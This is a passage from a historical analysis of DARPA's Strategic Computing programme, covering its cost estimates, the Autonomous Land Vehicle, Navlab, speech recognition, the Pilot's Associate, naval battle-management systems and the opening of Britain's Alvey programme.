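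The planners based the total on the number of researchers needed, not on the cost of each target. They assumed that the programme needed about ten new research communities for the technology and another five to ten for the applications. From earlier work such as computer networking, they thought each community would need at least 100 professionals for eight to ten years. This came to nearly $150 million a year at the peak, or $75,000 to $100,000 per person. They reported that a more detailed estimate for the first few years gave a similar result.

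This was a reasonable way to estimate the cost of a large research effort, but it provides little support for the dates. Those 100 people would cost about the same whether they solved outdoor vision in 1992 or 2012. DARPA also acknowledged a shortage of specialists in AI and chip design, and the Defense Science Board counted fewer than ten first-rate university programmes in machine intelligence.

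### How firm were the dates?

DARPA's planners expected to change the plan as the technology developed, and wrote that "this should be viewed as a dynamic process". They left the budgets for 1987 and 1988 open until they could see how much progress had been made. They also wrote that their timelines were "not a closed system 'PERT' chart". In PERT, a scheduling method the US Navy developed for its Polaris missile submarines, managers list every task and which tasks must come first, then calculate when the whole project will finish. DARPA wanted its schedule to leave room for discoveries and for whichever technologies won its competitions.

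The plan changed quickly, though not always because of discoveries. DARPA had intended to set up production lines for gallium arsenide chips, which withstand radiation better than silicon ones. In 1984 this work moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

These caveats are a fair reason not to treat the plan as a contract, but they are less convincing as evidence that the dates were only aspirations. They mostly concern how DARPA would reach its goals, allowing it to replace a chip, a computer or even the land vehicle. None gives a range of dates for a functional objective or the odds of meeting it. DARPA also intended to test the results against the applications' requirements. For the pilot's associate, it planned to compare pilots' performance with and without the system on instrumented combat ranges. The planners concluded that the goals were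 achievable if the country followed the plan.

An earlier version, from July 1983, said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". As Roland and Shiman point out, nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come or what it will look like, so the engineers building the applications had little information to work from.

Some sympathetic experts thought the schedule was the weak point. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1985, judged the programme "basically sound" but "flawed by overscheduling perhaps". Members of the Defense Science Board panel disagreed mainly about when the applications could arrive.

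The dates are best treated as forecasts of what leading researchers thought possible with enough money and no major setbacks. The planners had warned that the schedule would change, so a delay of a year or two would be little reason to fault them. But their caveats do not account for a capability that was still far out of reach when the programme ended.

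## The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The autonomous land vehicle, or ALV, was the most public test of DARPA's 1983 plan. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official behind it, issued press releases and invited journalists to watch the vehicle drive. In August 1984 the agency awarded the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract. The company had experience with remotely operated vehicles and a good test site near Denver. The University of Maryland, which was already developing a vision system, supplied the first method for finding the road.

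The vehicle was a white fibreglass box about 3 metres high and more than 4 metres long, on eight wheels. It carried a diesel engine, three racks of computers and an air conditioner. It turned like a tank, by slowing or stopping the wheels on one side. Martin Marietta bought most of the parts off the shelf because the first demonstration was only months away.

### From camera to steering

Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, describe the control loop that the company's engineers built for that demonstration:

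1. A colour video camera takes a picture. The computer combines the red, green and blue parts so that the road stands out, blurs the result to hide the texture of the surface, and marks each point as road or not road.
2. The vision program traces the edges of the road area.
3. It converts the edges from positions in the picture to positions on the ground. Because a single picture does not show distance, the program assumes that the nearest stretch of road is level with the vehicle's wheels and that the two edges stay parallel after that.
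4. It calculates a row of points along the middle of the road, which the engineers called the scene model. Each point has a confidence score, based on how well the road's calculated width matches its known width.
5. A second program checks the scene model against the previous one. If the two fit well enough, it draws a smooth path through the points.
6. A third program steers. Every 40 milliseconds, it compares the vehicle's position and heading with the path and corrects the difference.

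The vision program needed about 2.4 seconds per picture, long enough for 60 steering corrections. The vehicle was therefore always following a path computed from an earlier picture, and the next path had to be ready before the vehicle reached the end of the current one.

The engineers calculated how fast the vision program had to be. The vehicle was 3 metres wide on a 6-metre road, and they wanted to keep it within 0.5 metres of the centre line. They estimated the error at 0.3 metres plus 0.02 metres for every metre of path, so a path could be at most (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.02 = 10 metres long. The computer takes one processing time to turn a picture into a path, and the vehicle then follows that path for another processing time while the computer works on the next picture. The limit is therefore:

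speed × 2 × processing time < 10 metres

Taking one picture every 5 metres allows 3.6 seconds per picture at 5 km/h, but would allow only 0.3 seconds at the 60 km/h in DARPA's plan.

### The demonstrations

DARPA had planned the first demonstration for November 1985. In late 1984 it added an easier one for May, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The vehicle had to follow a kilometre of paved road and could drive blind, using a stored map, for up to a quarter of the distance.

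According to Roland and Shiman's chapter *Putting SC to Work*, the Autonomous Land Vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 870 of those metres under visual control. Its average speed was about 3.5 km/h, below the required 5 km/h. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) states that the vehicle travelled at 5 km/h, which may be its speed when nothing delayed it.

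Slow vision processing could explain the low average speed. The vehicle produced 238 scene models on the run, or one every 4.5 seconds, and at that rate the engineers' formula allows only about 4 km/h. The second program also overrode the vision program 18 times. Most of these overrides covered less than a metre, so a few long ones must account for nearly all of the 146 metres that the vehicle drove without vision.

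The ALV was still a large advance. The corridor robot in DARPA's 1983 estimates had needed 15 minutes for each metre, and the ALV needed about one second. But the ALV had an easier scene to analyse, because it only had to find one wide strip of road and did not have to avoid anything.

The table compares later results with the schedule given in two 1985 papers, one by Lowrie and colleagues and the other by Leighty and Lane. Where the table lists two distances, the papers differ.

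| Date | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h, at least 75 per cent under visual control | 1,016 m at about 3.5 km/h, 86 per cent under visual control |
| November 1985 | 2 or 5 km at up to 10 km/h, with no blind driving | Passed, though the vehicle was often erratic |
| 1986 | 5 or 20 km at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles on the road | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: drove round obstacles, and reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch |
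| 1987 | 5 or 10 km cross-country at up to 5 km/h | Summer: off-road trial round natural obstacles. November: road run at up to 20 km/h, and up to 8 km/h round obstacles |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | DARPA cancelled the programme in April |

For November 1985, the engineers added a laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever its beam hits. It could detect obstacles and find the road by its shape. But Leighty and Lane report that at 10 km/h the image processor was almost at its limit and could not analyse laser and camera data at the same time.

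The vision program still took about two seconds per picture in 1986, when the vehicle first reached 20 km/h. At that speed, the required path is about 22 metres under the formula. By the engineers' 1985 estimate, the error on such a path is about 0.75 metres, which would keep the vehicle on the road but not within the original limit.

The trial run by the aerospace company Hughes in the summer of 1987 was probably the programme's best technical result. *Autonomous cross-country navigation with the ALV* (Daily, Harris and colleagues, 1988) describes it as the first cross-country driving by a robot vehicle using both a map and sensors. The software planned a preferred route from a digital map, and the vehicle steered round gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes, including obstacles that were not on the map.

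At the formal demonstration that November, the vehicle drove on a road, averaging 14 km/h against a required 10 and steering around plastic trash cans. The target it beat was much closer to the schedule's 1986 goal than to its 1987 goal, so the public demonstrations had slipped by about a year.

### Shadows, dirt and low sun

The programme fell behind schedule largely because finding a road outdoors was harder than Kelly or Martin Marietta had expected. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987), by the company's vision team, explains the main method. The road surface was slightly blue and the dirt beside it was reddish, so the program subtracted each point's blue brightness from its red brightness and classified low results as road and high results as dirt.

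The following brightness values are invented. Suppose the program counts anything below 30 as road.

| Surface | Red | Green | Blue | Red minus blue | Blue as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road in sun | 100 | 100 | 120 | −20 | 38% |
| Dirt in sun | 160 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 22% |
| Road in shade | 25 | 25 | 30 | −5 | 38% |
| Dirt in shade | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 22% |

The program gets the first three surfaces right but mistakes shaded dirt for road, because shade shrinks the difference between red and blue. It could instead use blue's share of the total, which is the same in sun and shade in this example. Turk and colleagues found that this worked well on very sunny days, when shadows were a problem. But this approach relies on shade dimming every colour about equally, and they found subtraction more dependable overall.

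Other problems came from the test site. Heavy vehicles working around the ALV tracked dirt onto the road, making it look like the shoulder. In autumn, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the surface. The Colorado weather and the eight-ton ALV damaged the road, and repairs left patches of a different colour. Roland and Shiman write that the system's performance varied from month to month, and even from one test to the next.

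Working out the shape of the road was also difficult, and the team went through several methods:

- The first used the point where the two edges of the road seem to meet in the distance. It had worked in the laboratory, but a pothole at the edge could make the road appear to fold back over the vehicle.
- The "flat-earth" method assumed that all the visible road was level with the wheels. It was fast, but it failed on hills, and the camera's angle changed whenever the vehicle rocked.
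- The "hill-and-dale" method raised or lowered the road in the model to keep its width constant. If the vision program made the road slightly too wide, the model showed a climb, and the method also failed on banked curves and at junctions.
- A "zero-bank" method handled curves better but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

A faster computer would have helped with the zero-bank method, so DARPA had some reason to count on better hardware. It would have helped less with shaded dirt, because the subtraction method gives the same wrong answer at any speed. In 1991, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, who had worked on the problem since 1984, still held that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

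### Research contracts after the vehicle

DARPA meant its vision researchers to solve these problems and pass their software to Martin Marietta, but most of them started later than the company did. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Rochester received their contracts in January 1985. MIT and the company Advanced Decision Systems received theirs in August, three months after the first demonstration. General Electric, Honeywell and Columbia University did not receive theirs until 1986.

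In the Good Science Project's account of Strategic Computing as a whole, DARPA hurried the basic research, while the applications often spent a year or two on preliminary studies. The pilot's associate fits that account, since its main work began in 1986, but the contract dates show that DARPA hurried the ALV.

The schedule was also tighter than the vision researchers had advised. Kelly asked them what they could achieve and when, found their answers too conservative and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". After they objected, he agreed to a compromise that he thought too easy and they thought too hard. The researchers had a financial reason to be optimistic, so their objections deserved particular attention.

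Martin Marietta had to concentrate on the next demonstration. In December 1985 DARPA added a yearly preview of the technology for the following demonstration. The engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. They also chose methods that would work on the test road, even if those methods were useless elsewhere. The obstacle-avoidance program from Advanced Decision Systems worked only on roads, so it could not even be tested in a car park.

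Outside researchers also had practical difficulties. They mostly wrote software for the Unix operating system, which Martin Marietta's computers did not run at first. They could not send programs to the company over the ARPANET, DARPA's computer network, because it had no connection until at least late 1987. Chuck Thorpe, who led road-following research at Carnegie Mellon, feared that the programme was sacrificing its scientific goals to "engineering and demos".

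The demonstrations had some research value, since outdoor driving exposed faults that laboratory tests had missed. Turk and colleagues wrote that they often learned more from analysing a failed test than from a success. But the programme could have lost its support in Congress after a public failure, so the company had good reason to avoid the risky experiments that might have taught it most.

Cooperation improved once Martin Marietta's staff realised how hard their task was. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon gave them programs for planning paths and detecting obstacles. In the summer of 1987 the company received Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had developed for Strategic Computing. *Obstacle avoidance perception processing for the autonomous land vehicle* (Dunlay, 1988) describes using Warp to find obstacles in laser images. DARPA's technology base was finally contributing to the vehicle,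 as the 1983 plan had intended, but the programme had only months left.

### Cancellation

On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful road demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the programme. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He complained that the company spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to combine for a demonstration. Kanade's university was developing a rival vehicle with DARPA's money, so he was not a neutral judge. But an outside observer had already raised a similar concern that the pressure of demonstrations was encouraging the company to cut corners.

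On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the ALV only as a test vehicle for researchers. Few researchers used it when this second phase began in March 1988. Many were more interested in taking its recorded images back to their laboratories. The first phase had cost over $13 million. Running the test vehicle would cost $3 million to $4 million a year, with another $2 million for related projects.

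The Army, which might have defended the programme, had no requirement for a robot combat vehicle and had shown little interest. One officer objected that the ALV was huge, slow and white, and would be an easy target. He had misunderstood its purpose, but DARPA had never secured the Army's support, even though the Army was supposed to use the technology. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988, days after Kelly left, and Martin Marietta stopped work that winter.

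### The 1983 mission and the vehicle of 1987

| DARPA's mission for the vehicle | What the ALV had done by the end of 1987 |
|---|---|
| Travel up to 50 km cross-country | At least 4.5 km, on a road |
| Reach up to 60 km/h | 20 km/h on a clear road, 8 km/h round obstacles |
| Plan a route from a digital map | Done off road |
| Avoid obstacles | Done with trash cans on a road, and with gullies, bushes and rocks off it |
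| Correct its position by recognising landmarks | Matched the road to a stored map; landmarks were due in 1988 |
| Identify targets and report its findings | Not in any demonstration planned up to 1990 |

The ALV came closest to the mission in planning routes and avoiding obstacles, and the cross-country trial is good evidence that both could work outside a laboratory. It was much further from being able to travel long distances over varied ground without help.

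Cancellation only partly explains why the ALV never drove 50 km cross-country or carried out a reconnaissance task. The demonstration schedule included neither, and ended in 1990 with 20 km through wooded terrain and 50 km on roads at up to 50 km/h.

Computing speed was a smaller obstacle to road-following than a reader of the 1983 plan might think. By the engineers' formula, following the same road at 60 km/h with the original precision would require a vision program about seven times as fast as the 1986 version. The vehicle would also have to see far enough ahead to stop, and hills and curves cause larger errors in a flat-earth model over longer distances.

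### Navlab and ALVINN

Carnegie Mellon began its road-following work in October 1984 with Terregator, a six-wheeled robot linked by radio to a laboratory computer. It had problems much like the ALV's. In a park near the campus, the robot had trouble detecting the edges of the grey path with its cameras and sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, so the researchers marked the edges with masking tape.

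In May 1985 the university proposed to convert Chevrolet vans into mobile laboratories, which it later called Navlabs. It expected to build the first two for less than $1.2 million. The ALV's $13 million is not entirely comparable, because it covers years of development work and the Navlab figure covers only the vehicles. After budget cuts in 1986, DARPA paid for only one van.

Navlab's researchers could ride in the vehicle with its computers. They had no public demonstrations to prepare for, so they could try risky methods at very low speeds. In early tests, the vehicle moved at 10 centimetres per second, about a tenth of the ALV's average speed in May 1985. Thorpe's group deliberately looked for bad light and rough ground, which Martin Marietta had good reason to avoid before a demonstration.

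DARPA had also asked Carnegie Mellon to combine the other researchers' programs into one vision system. The group made a serious attempt but found that programs from elsewhere were hard to connect and usually worked badly outdoors, so it eventually decided to write its own. This was good for Navlab, but it meant that very little of the other vision research reached a working vehicle.

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon took a different approach in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), short for "an autonomous land vehicle in a neural network". A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical weights. ALVINN learned to steer from images of roads paired with the correct steering direction, so the programmer did not have to specify that roads are blue or that the ground is flat. Its main weakness was that it could be unreliable on roads unlike those in its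 training examples.

After the ALV's cancellation, Carnegie Mellon built Navlab II on an Army truck, with money from a later DARPA programme that had the Army's full support. The vehicle used neural networks, which Strategic Computing's planners had discounted, and drove at up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) on the highway. This exceeded the 60 km/h in the 1983 plan, but DARPA had wanted that speed for cross-country missions, without a highway's smooth surface, clear markings and gentle curves.

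Kelly told FlightGlobal in 2010 that the ALV was the first vehicle to navigate by laser scanner and that almost everything then in use had originated with it. The first claim is doubtful because Carnegie Mellon had fitted the same kind of scanner to Terregator by May 1985, when the ALV was still driving with only a camera. The second gives too little credit to Navlab, which continued for years after the ALV stopped. Carnegie Mellon had built five Navlabs by 1995, and the third was a faculty member's Honda Accord that used a notebook computer.

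## DARPA's work on speech, cockpit and battle management, and how the programme ended

DARPA's speech research came much closer to its schedule than the land vehicle did. The 1983 plan called for a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary by fiscal year 1988 and one with 10,000 words by 1992. Carnegie Mellon had a 1,000-word system on time, and by late 1992 DARPA was running tests with vocabularies of up to 20,000 words. The researchers succeeded largely because they trained computers on recordings instead of programming in what experts knew about speech.

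### How a hidden Markov model recognises speech

In ordinary speech there are no gaps between words, and each sound changes with the sounds around it. A hidden Markov model deals with this variation by probability. Makhoul and Schwartz (1995), in *State of the art in continuous speech recognition*, describe a typical system, which works as follows:

1. Every 10 milliseconds, the computer measures how the sound's energy is spread across high and low frequencies. It replaces the measurement with the closest of 256 stored patterns, so a second of speech becomes a string of 100 pattern numbers.
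2. Each speech sound has a model with three states, which roughly represent its beginning, middle and end. Each state has its own probability of producing each pattern. It also has probabilities of moving to a later state or of repeating, which allows for drawn-out sounds.
3. The computer multiplies these probabilities along a route through the states. The result measures how likely the model is to have produced the recorded patterns by that route.
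4. A pronunciation dictionary links the sound models into words, and a grammar limits or weights the words that can come next. The program then searches for the most probable sequence of words.

The states are "hidden" because a recording reveals only the patterns and not the states that produced them.

Suppose three patterns arrive, and the program compares its models for "s" and "f". In both models, the chance of moving to the next state is 0.5. The three states of "s" produce these patterns with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, so "s" scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015. The states of "f" produce them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so "f" scores 0.0015. On these invented numbers, "s" is ten times as likely. The sound models cannot distinguish "right" from "write", because the words sound the same, but a grammar can, because "right" follows "turn" far more often than "write"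 does.

To train the models, researchers need recordings, a transcript of the words and the dictionary. They don't have to mark where each sound begins. The computer starts with rough probabilities, uses them to line up the recordings with the transcript, and then adjusts the probabilities to fit that alignment. It repeats the last two steps, and about five passes are usually enough.

Training speech systems on recordings avoided much of the labour that had slowed expert systems. A group could often improve its system by adding recordings and retraining it. People still had to supply the dictionary and design the models, but training produced most of the detailed knowledge. Faster computers therefore helped directly, because researchers could run a large experiment overnight and change the system the next day.

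The method was older than Strategic Computing. Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed the mathematics in the late 1960s, and researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon applied it to speech in the 1970s. DARPA's main contribution after 1984 was to make laboratories use the same recordings and take the same tests. Every six to nine months, the laboratories compared results and shared their methods. Makhoul and Schwartz report that the word error rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level in five years.

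### Sphinx and the 10,000-word target

Kai-Fu Lee developed Carnegie Mellon's system, Sphinx, for his doctorate and tested it on questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of 997 words. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*, he trained it on 4,200 sentences from 105 speakers and tested it on 150 sentences from 15 speakers. DARPA's 1988 target had allowed a system to adapt to each speaker, but Sphinx was speaker-independent, meaning it worked for people whose voices it had not been trained on.

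The error rates below come from two papers, *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* and *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989). The second describes an improved version of the system.

| Grammar | Perplexity | Word errors, original system | Word errors, improved system (May 1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 997 | 29% | 18% |
| List of words that may follow each word | 60 | 6% | 4% |
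| Probabilities for pairs of words | 20 | 4% | – |

Perplexity measures how much choice the grammar leaves. At a perplexity of 60, predicting the next word is about as hard as choosing among 60 equally likely words. Makhoul and Schwartz's rule of thumb is that errors grow with the square root of perplexity. Removing the grammar raised Sphinx's perplexity nearly 17-fold, so errors should have risen about fourfold, and they rose between four- and fivefold.

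The size of the vocabulary was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. With the same 997 words, the error rate could be 4 or 29 per cent, depending on how freely people could combine them. The naval test was also fairly easy because speakers read their sentences aloud in very quiet rooms, and the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences.

DARPA moved on to harder material. Marcus (1992) reports that the best systems had a word error rate of about 6 per cent on spontaneous questions about air travel, some with hesitations and false starts. In November 1992, DARPA held a test on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *November 1992 ARPA Continuous Speech Recognition Benchmark Tests Corpora and Instructions* describes versions with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, as well as a test of spontaneous dictation.

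These vocabularies fall on either side of the 10,000-word target. A later lecture table, ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, gives a typical error rate of 15 per cent for the 20,000-word task, or about three wrong words in a 20-word sentence. A commander could perhaps use such a system to search for a report, but would have to check every order it transcribed.

Roland and Shiman write that speech research exceeded its numerical targets and that 10,000-word systems were running by the end of the programme. This is a reasonable verdict on vocabulary, since the 1983 plan set no error rate, but it is too generous if the target meant a dependable system for battle management. DARPA had specified natural grammar and moderate noise, while the main tests used sentences read aloud, and Makhoul and Schwartz expected performance to fall with more noise. Even so, speech has the best claim of any AI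 research in the plan to have arrived roughly on time.

### The Pilot's Associate

Speech was only a small part of the Pilot's Associate, the Air Force's application. Early studies divided the work among five expert systems, one each to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, recommend tactics and manage communication with the pilot. The spoken vocabulary would be fewer than 100 words because fighter cockpits are noisy.

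Development of the Pilot's Associate began in 1986 with two teams. DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million to lead eight companies and university groups on air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million to lead three companies on attacks against ground targets. Lockheed and McDonnell both agreed to pay half of the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Advanced Tactical Fighter. Their investment is therefore only weak evidence that they expected the Pilot's Associate to work.

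The Good Science Project describes Lockheed's first major demonstration, a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, produced a new plan when the mission changed, advised the pilot on how to evade an attack and released flares. It ran at one-sixth of real-time speed, taking 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. Nobody considered this a failure, because the team was not using the fastest machines available and expected to move the software to parallel computers around 1990.

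A second demonstration, in November 1989, added reasoning from imperfect sensor data. By then the Air Force hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within about three years, but work on realistic combat situations exposed problems that greater speed alone could not solve.

The five expert systems had different objectives and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. If one recommended a turn to avoid a missile while another recommended saving fuel, the pilot would have to choose between them while under attack. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which linked the pilot's actions to the plans and goals they might serve. The system could then infer what the pilot was trying to do and adapt its advice. This helped, but the system still could not reliably recognise some enemy manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up.

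Carl Lizza, who managed the programme for the Air Force, and Sheila Banks, its chief engineer, wrote in 1991 that the design had often needed technology that did not exist. The missing technology included reasoning under uncertainty, models of pilots' behaviour, and methods for checking that an expert system was correct. Without such methods, the Air Force could not responsibly have put the system in a fighter even if it had performed well, because nobody would have known how it would behave in untested situations.

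By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not enter service. Banks and Lizza argued that it had still served its purpose by showing researchers what they needed to work on. They had an interest in saying so, but DARPA had wanted applications to "pull" research. But the 1983 plan had also promised Congress a useful military system, and by that standard the project failed. In their generally admiring history, *DARPA’s Impact on AI* (2020), Brachman, Gunning and Burke also conclude that the Pilot's Associate and the land vehicle did not succeed.

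The Pilot's Associate had military support, so a lack of it does not explain the outcome. Whereas the Army had shown little interest in the land vehicle, the Air Force had its own AI laboratories, ran most of the work on the Pilot's Associate and brought experienced aircrews into the design.

### Battle management at Pearl Harbor and at sea

DARPA's work on battle management produced something the Navy could use. The agency divided the work into a system for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, another for an aircraft carrier, and a third program for the Army, called AirLand Battle Management.

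The headquarters system was also supposed to have five expert systems to monitor the readiness of ships, compare American and enemy strength, simulate campaigns, draft operational plans and evaluate strategies. The developers put their computers in a room near the operational headquarters and gave them the same data the staff received. The equipment could not send anything back to the fleet's systems, so mistakes were harmless. Naval officers tried out each version and told the developers what to change.

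The developers installed the ship-monitoring system in June 1986 and demonstrated it by the end of August. According to the Good Science Project, by 1987 it could cut fifteen-hour tasks to as little as 90 minutes. It soon went into regular operation, while the other four systems were still in development or testing.

The tenfold saving is probably a best case, given the wording "as little as", but the Navy's decision to use the system is good evidence of its value. Like R1, the system improved through corrections from its users. The Navy's task was also more forgiving than the Air Force's, because a staff officer can take an hour to check a doubtful recommendation about which ship to send, while a pilot may have a few seconds.

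The Navy had not received everything in the 1983 plan. The first part it adopted tracked ships and helped assign them. This was valuable, but much closer to administration than to predicting what an enemy commander would do.

Users could question the headquarters system in English through IRUS, a program by the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). By 1986 IRUS had a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words, including naval terms. It is better understood as a program for interpreting questions, though the Good Science Project sometimes describes it as a speech recogniser. Recognising 5,000 spoken words in 1986 would have put IRUS far ahead of Sphinx, which had a vocabulary of fewer than 1,000 words two years later.

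The carrier system continued ZOG, a program that Allen Newell and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had started in the 1970s. The Navy installed the system on a ship for testing in early 1986 and took an improved version on a six-month tour later that year. It could not yet work in real time. Many of the university's researchers had no security clearance, so they developed the software with invented data and gave the Navy a new version twice a year. The Navy sent staff to the university to partly make up for this.

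It is also debatable how much of this success belongs to AI. Keith Uncapher, a computing researcher who had urged Newell to work on applications, recalled asking him afterwards how much AI there was in ZOG. Newell said there was none. He may have said this because AI researchers tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works. Even so, a useful program funded from an AI budget is not necessarily evidence for the forecasts in the 1983 plan.

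### DART and the claim of repayment

DARPA developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. American forces used it during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 to plan the transport of troops and equipment. A plan could involve up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo, and DART could produce in hours what had previously taken weeks.

DARPA later claimed that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. The claim is hard to assess because it usually appears without a figure for either the savings or the investment. Strategic Computing was supposed to raise DARPA's annual AI budget from $14 million to $44 million. At the higher rate, the seven years from 1984 to 1990 would have cost about $300 million, excluding any spending in the 1960s and 1970s. For the claim to be true, DART would have had to save at least several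 hundred million dollars.

That is possible in a war that cost tens of billions, but it depends on what the planners would have done without DART. They would still have moved the army, perhaps later or with more wasted trips, and the monetary value of an earlier arrival is hard to estimate. The agency making the claim had also spent the money. DART is good evidence that planning software could be very useful in an emergency, but not that DARPA's dated forecasts were sound, because a transport planner was not among the three applications of 1983.

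### The generic expert-system tools

The Navy's developers had to build their expert systems one at a time, which DARPA had hoped to avoid. MYCIN had taken about twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. At that rate, a system with the 30,000 rules in DARPA's plan would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA had therefore wanted a general-purpose shell that developers could use for a ship, an aircraft or a vehicle.

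In February 1984, Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI programmes, invited proposals and received about fifty. He chose Teknowledge to build the general tool and funded five narrower projects on topics such as knowledge acquisition and reasoning under uncertainty. Lynn Conway insisted on a second general tool, so Ohlander also chose IntelliCorp. Both companies were young, and neither had built anything so complex. Roland and Shiman find it remarkable that these were the best proposals available.

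IntelliCorp promised to extend KEE, its existing shell, so that it could consider several hypothetical situations at once, plan its own work, explain its conclusions and help people enter knowledge. Researchers had built programs with each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them. The company's demonstration included a substantial part of what it had promised, and some of the features went into later versions of KEE. After Richard Fikes, who led the research, left in October 1987, his colleagues continued with their own parts of the larger tool, but the parts did not work together.

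Teknowledge designed its tool, ABE, to let separate programs cooperate even if they used different languages or ran on different computers. It arrived late and lacked some of the abilities the company had promised. Developers used it for a prototype of one of the Pearl Harbor systems and to model the Pilot's Associate, but Teknowledge could not sell it. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, wanted its expert systems in C, but ABE was in Lisp. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating it.

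The targets shrank over time. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work on ABE, wrote in a 1987 encyclopedia article that the aim was rule bases of 10,000 rules or more, a third of the figure in the 1983 plan. In the encyclopedia's 1992 edition, he gave no target for speed and wrote that the field still had no theory of how to enlarge rule-based systems while keeping them intelligible. The second article carries particular weight because he had earlier been one of the technology's strongest advocates.

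Acquiring the knowledge would still have been the main burden for developers using a general tool, as it was with the commercial shells. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge made mistakes, but better-managed companies would have faced the same problem.

### Jack Schwartz and the end of Strategic Computing

DARPA's computing budget was already under pressure when the agency renewed both companies' contracts in 1986. In September 1987, Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, took charge of the computing office. He had just published an essay on the limits of AI, arguing that the field had no unifying principles. He thought expert systems relied on clever programming for narrow tasks, so success in one area helped little with the next.

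Schwartz soon travelled to the West Coast to review the AI contractors. He sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and had each project leader stand at the other and justify the funding in fifteen minutes or less. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque" and was certain that Schwartz had come to kill the projects. Schwartz instead let the current contracts continue, though without full funding, and told both companies to finish by the end of fiscal year 1990.

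Fikes and Hayes-Roth had lost money and support, and they understandably remembered Schwartz as an executioner. His cuts made it harder to finish the tools. But the cuts came three years into the work, and Hayes-Roth himself later largely agreed with Schwartz's argument about the lack of theory. DARPA's retreat was also part of a wider loss of confidence in AI, as the commercial market was collapsing at the same time.

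DARPA also scaled back its vision goals before it cancelled the land vehicle. A 1987 plan for the second half of the programme dropped the goal of carrying out reconnaissance in a changing environment. It also dropped DARPA's most ambitious vision target, a promise that vision programs would run at a trillion instructions per second by 1992.

DARPA continued to invest in parallel computers, which were easier to defend than AI because officials could measure a machine's speed without deciding whether it understood anything. The High-Performance Computing Act, which became law in December 1991, set up a programme across several federal agencies for faster computers and networks. Its advocates wanted to use the machines for "grand challenges" in science, such as modelling the climate.

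By 1993, high-performance computing had replaced machine intelligence as the goal, and Strategic Computing no longer existed as a separate programme. This was a considerable change, since Cooper had asked Congress in 1983 for machines that could process symbols, and many of the new scientific problems were mainly arithmetic.

Strategic Computing cost about $1.0 billion over ten years, an average of $100 million a year. Its planners had expected spending to peak at nearly $150 million a year, so they had less money than they wanted, but the shortfall was too small for budget cuts alone to explain the results.

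Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced important advances but never achieved machine intelligence. They call its record in AI mixed, with speech and language doing best, vision falling furthest short, and the general expert-system tool proving impossible to build with the knowledge of the time. Their verdict on language is slightly generous, because developers had to write the explanation and knowledge-gathering features separately for each application. Their broader judgement fits the evidence well, since DARPA had hoped to build its applications on general technology, but its most useful results mostly came from systems built for one narrow task.

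## Britain's Alvey programme

The British government promised Parliament products that British companies could sell, whereas DARPA's planners had promised Congress useful military machines. In April 1983 the government accepted most of the Alvey Committee's report and agreed to support five years of joint research by companies and universities. The committee's plan contained few predictions of what computers would be able to do by a given year, so Alvey is a poor example of a failed AI forecast. But it shows how hard it was to turn AI research into products.

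### Four technologies and who paid

The committee reported in September 1982 and recommended work in four areas, which it called "enabling technologies" because many products could draw on them:

- very large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts huge numbers of circuits on one chip
- software engineering, the methods for producing reliable programs
- intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), the programme's name for AI
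- the man-machine interface, which covered speech, images, displays and ease of use

John Alvey wanted to start from the market. At the first meeting he argued for about an hour that the committee needed something like a business case, then gave up and agreed to discuss technologies. The story comes from a memoir by the programme's director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen, which Ostler (1990) reviewed in *The Alvey Programme*.

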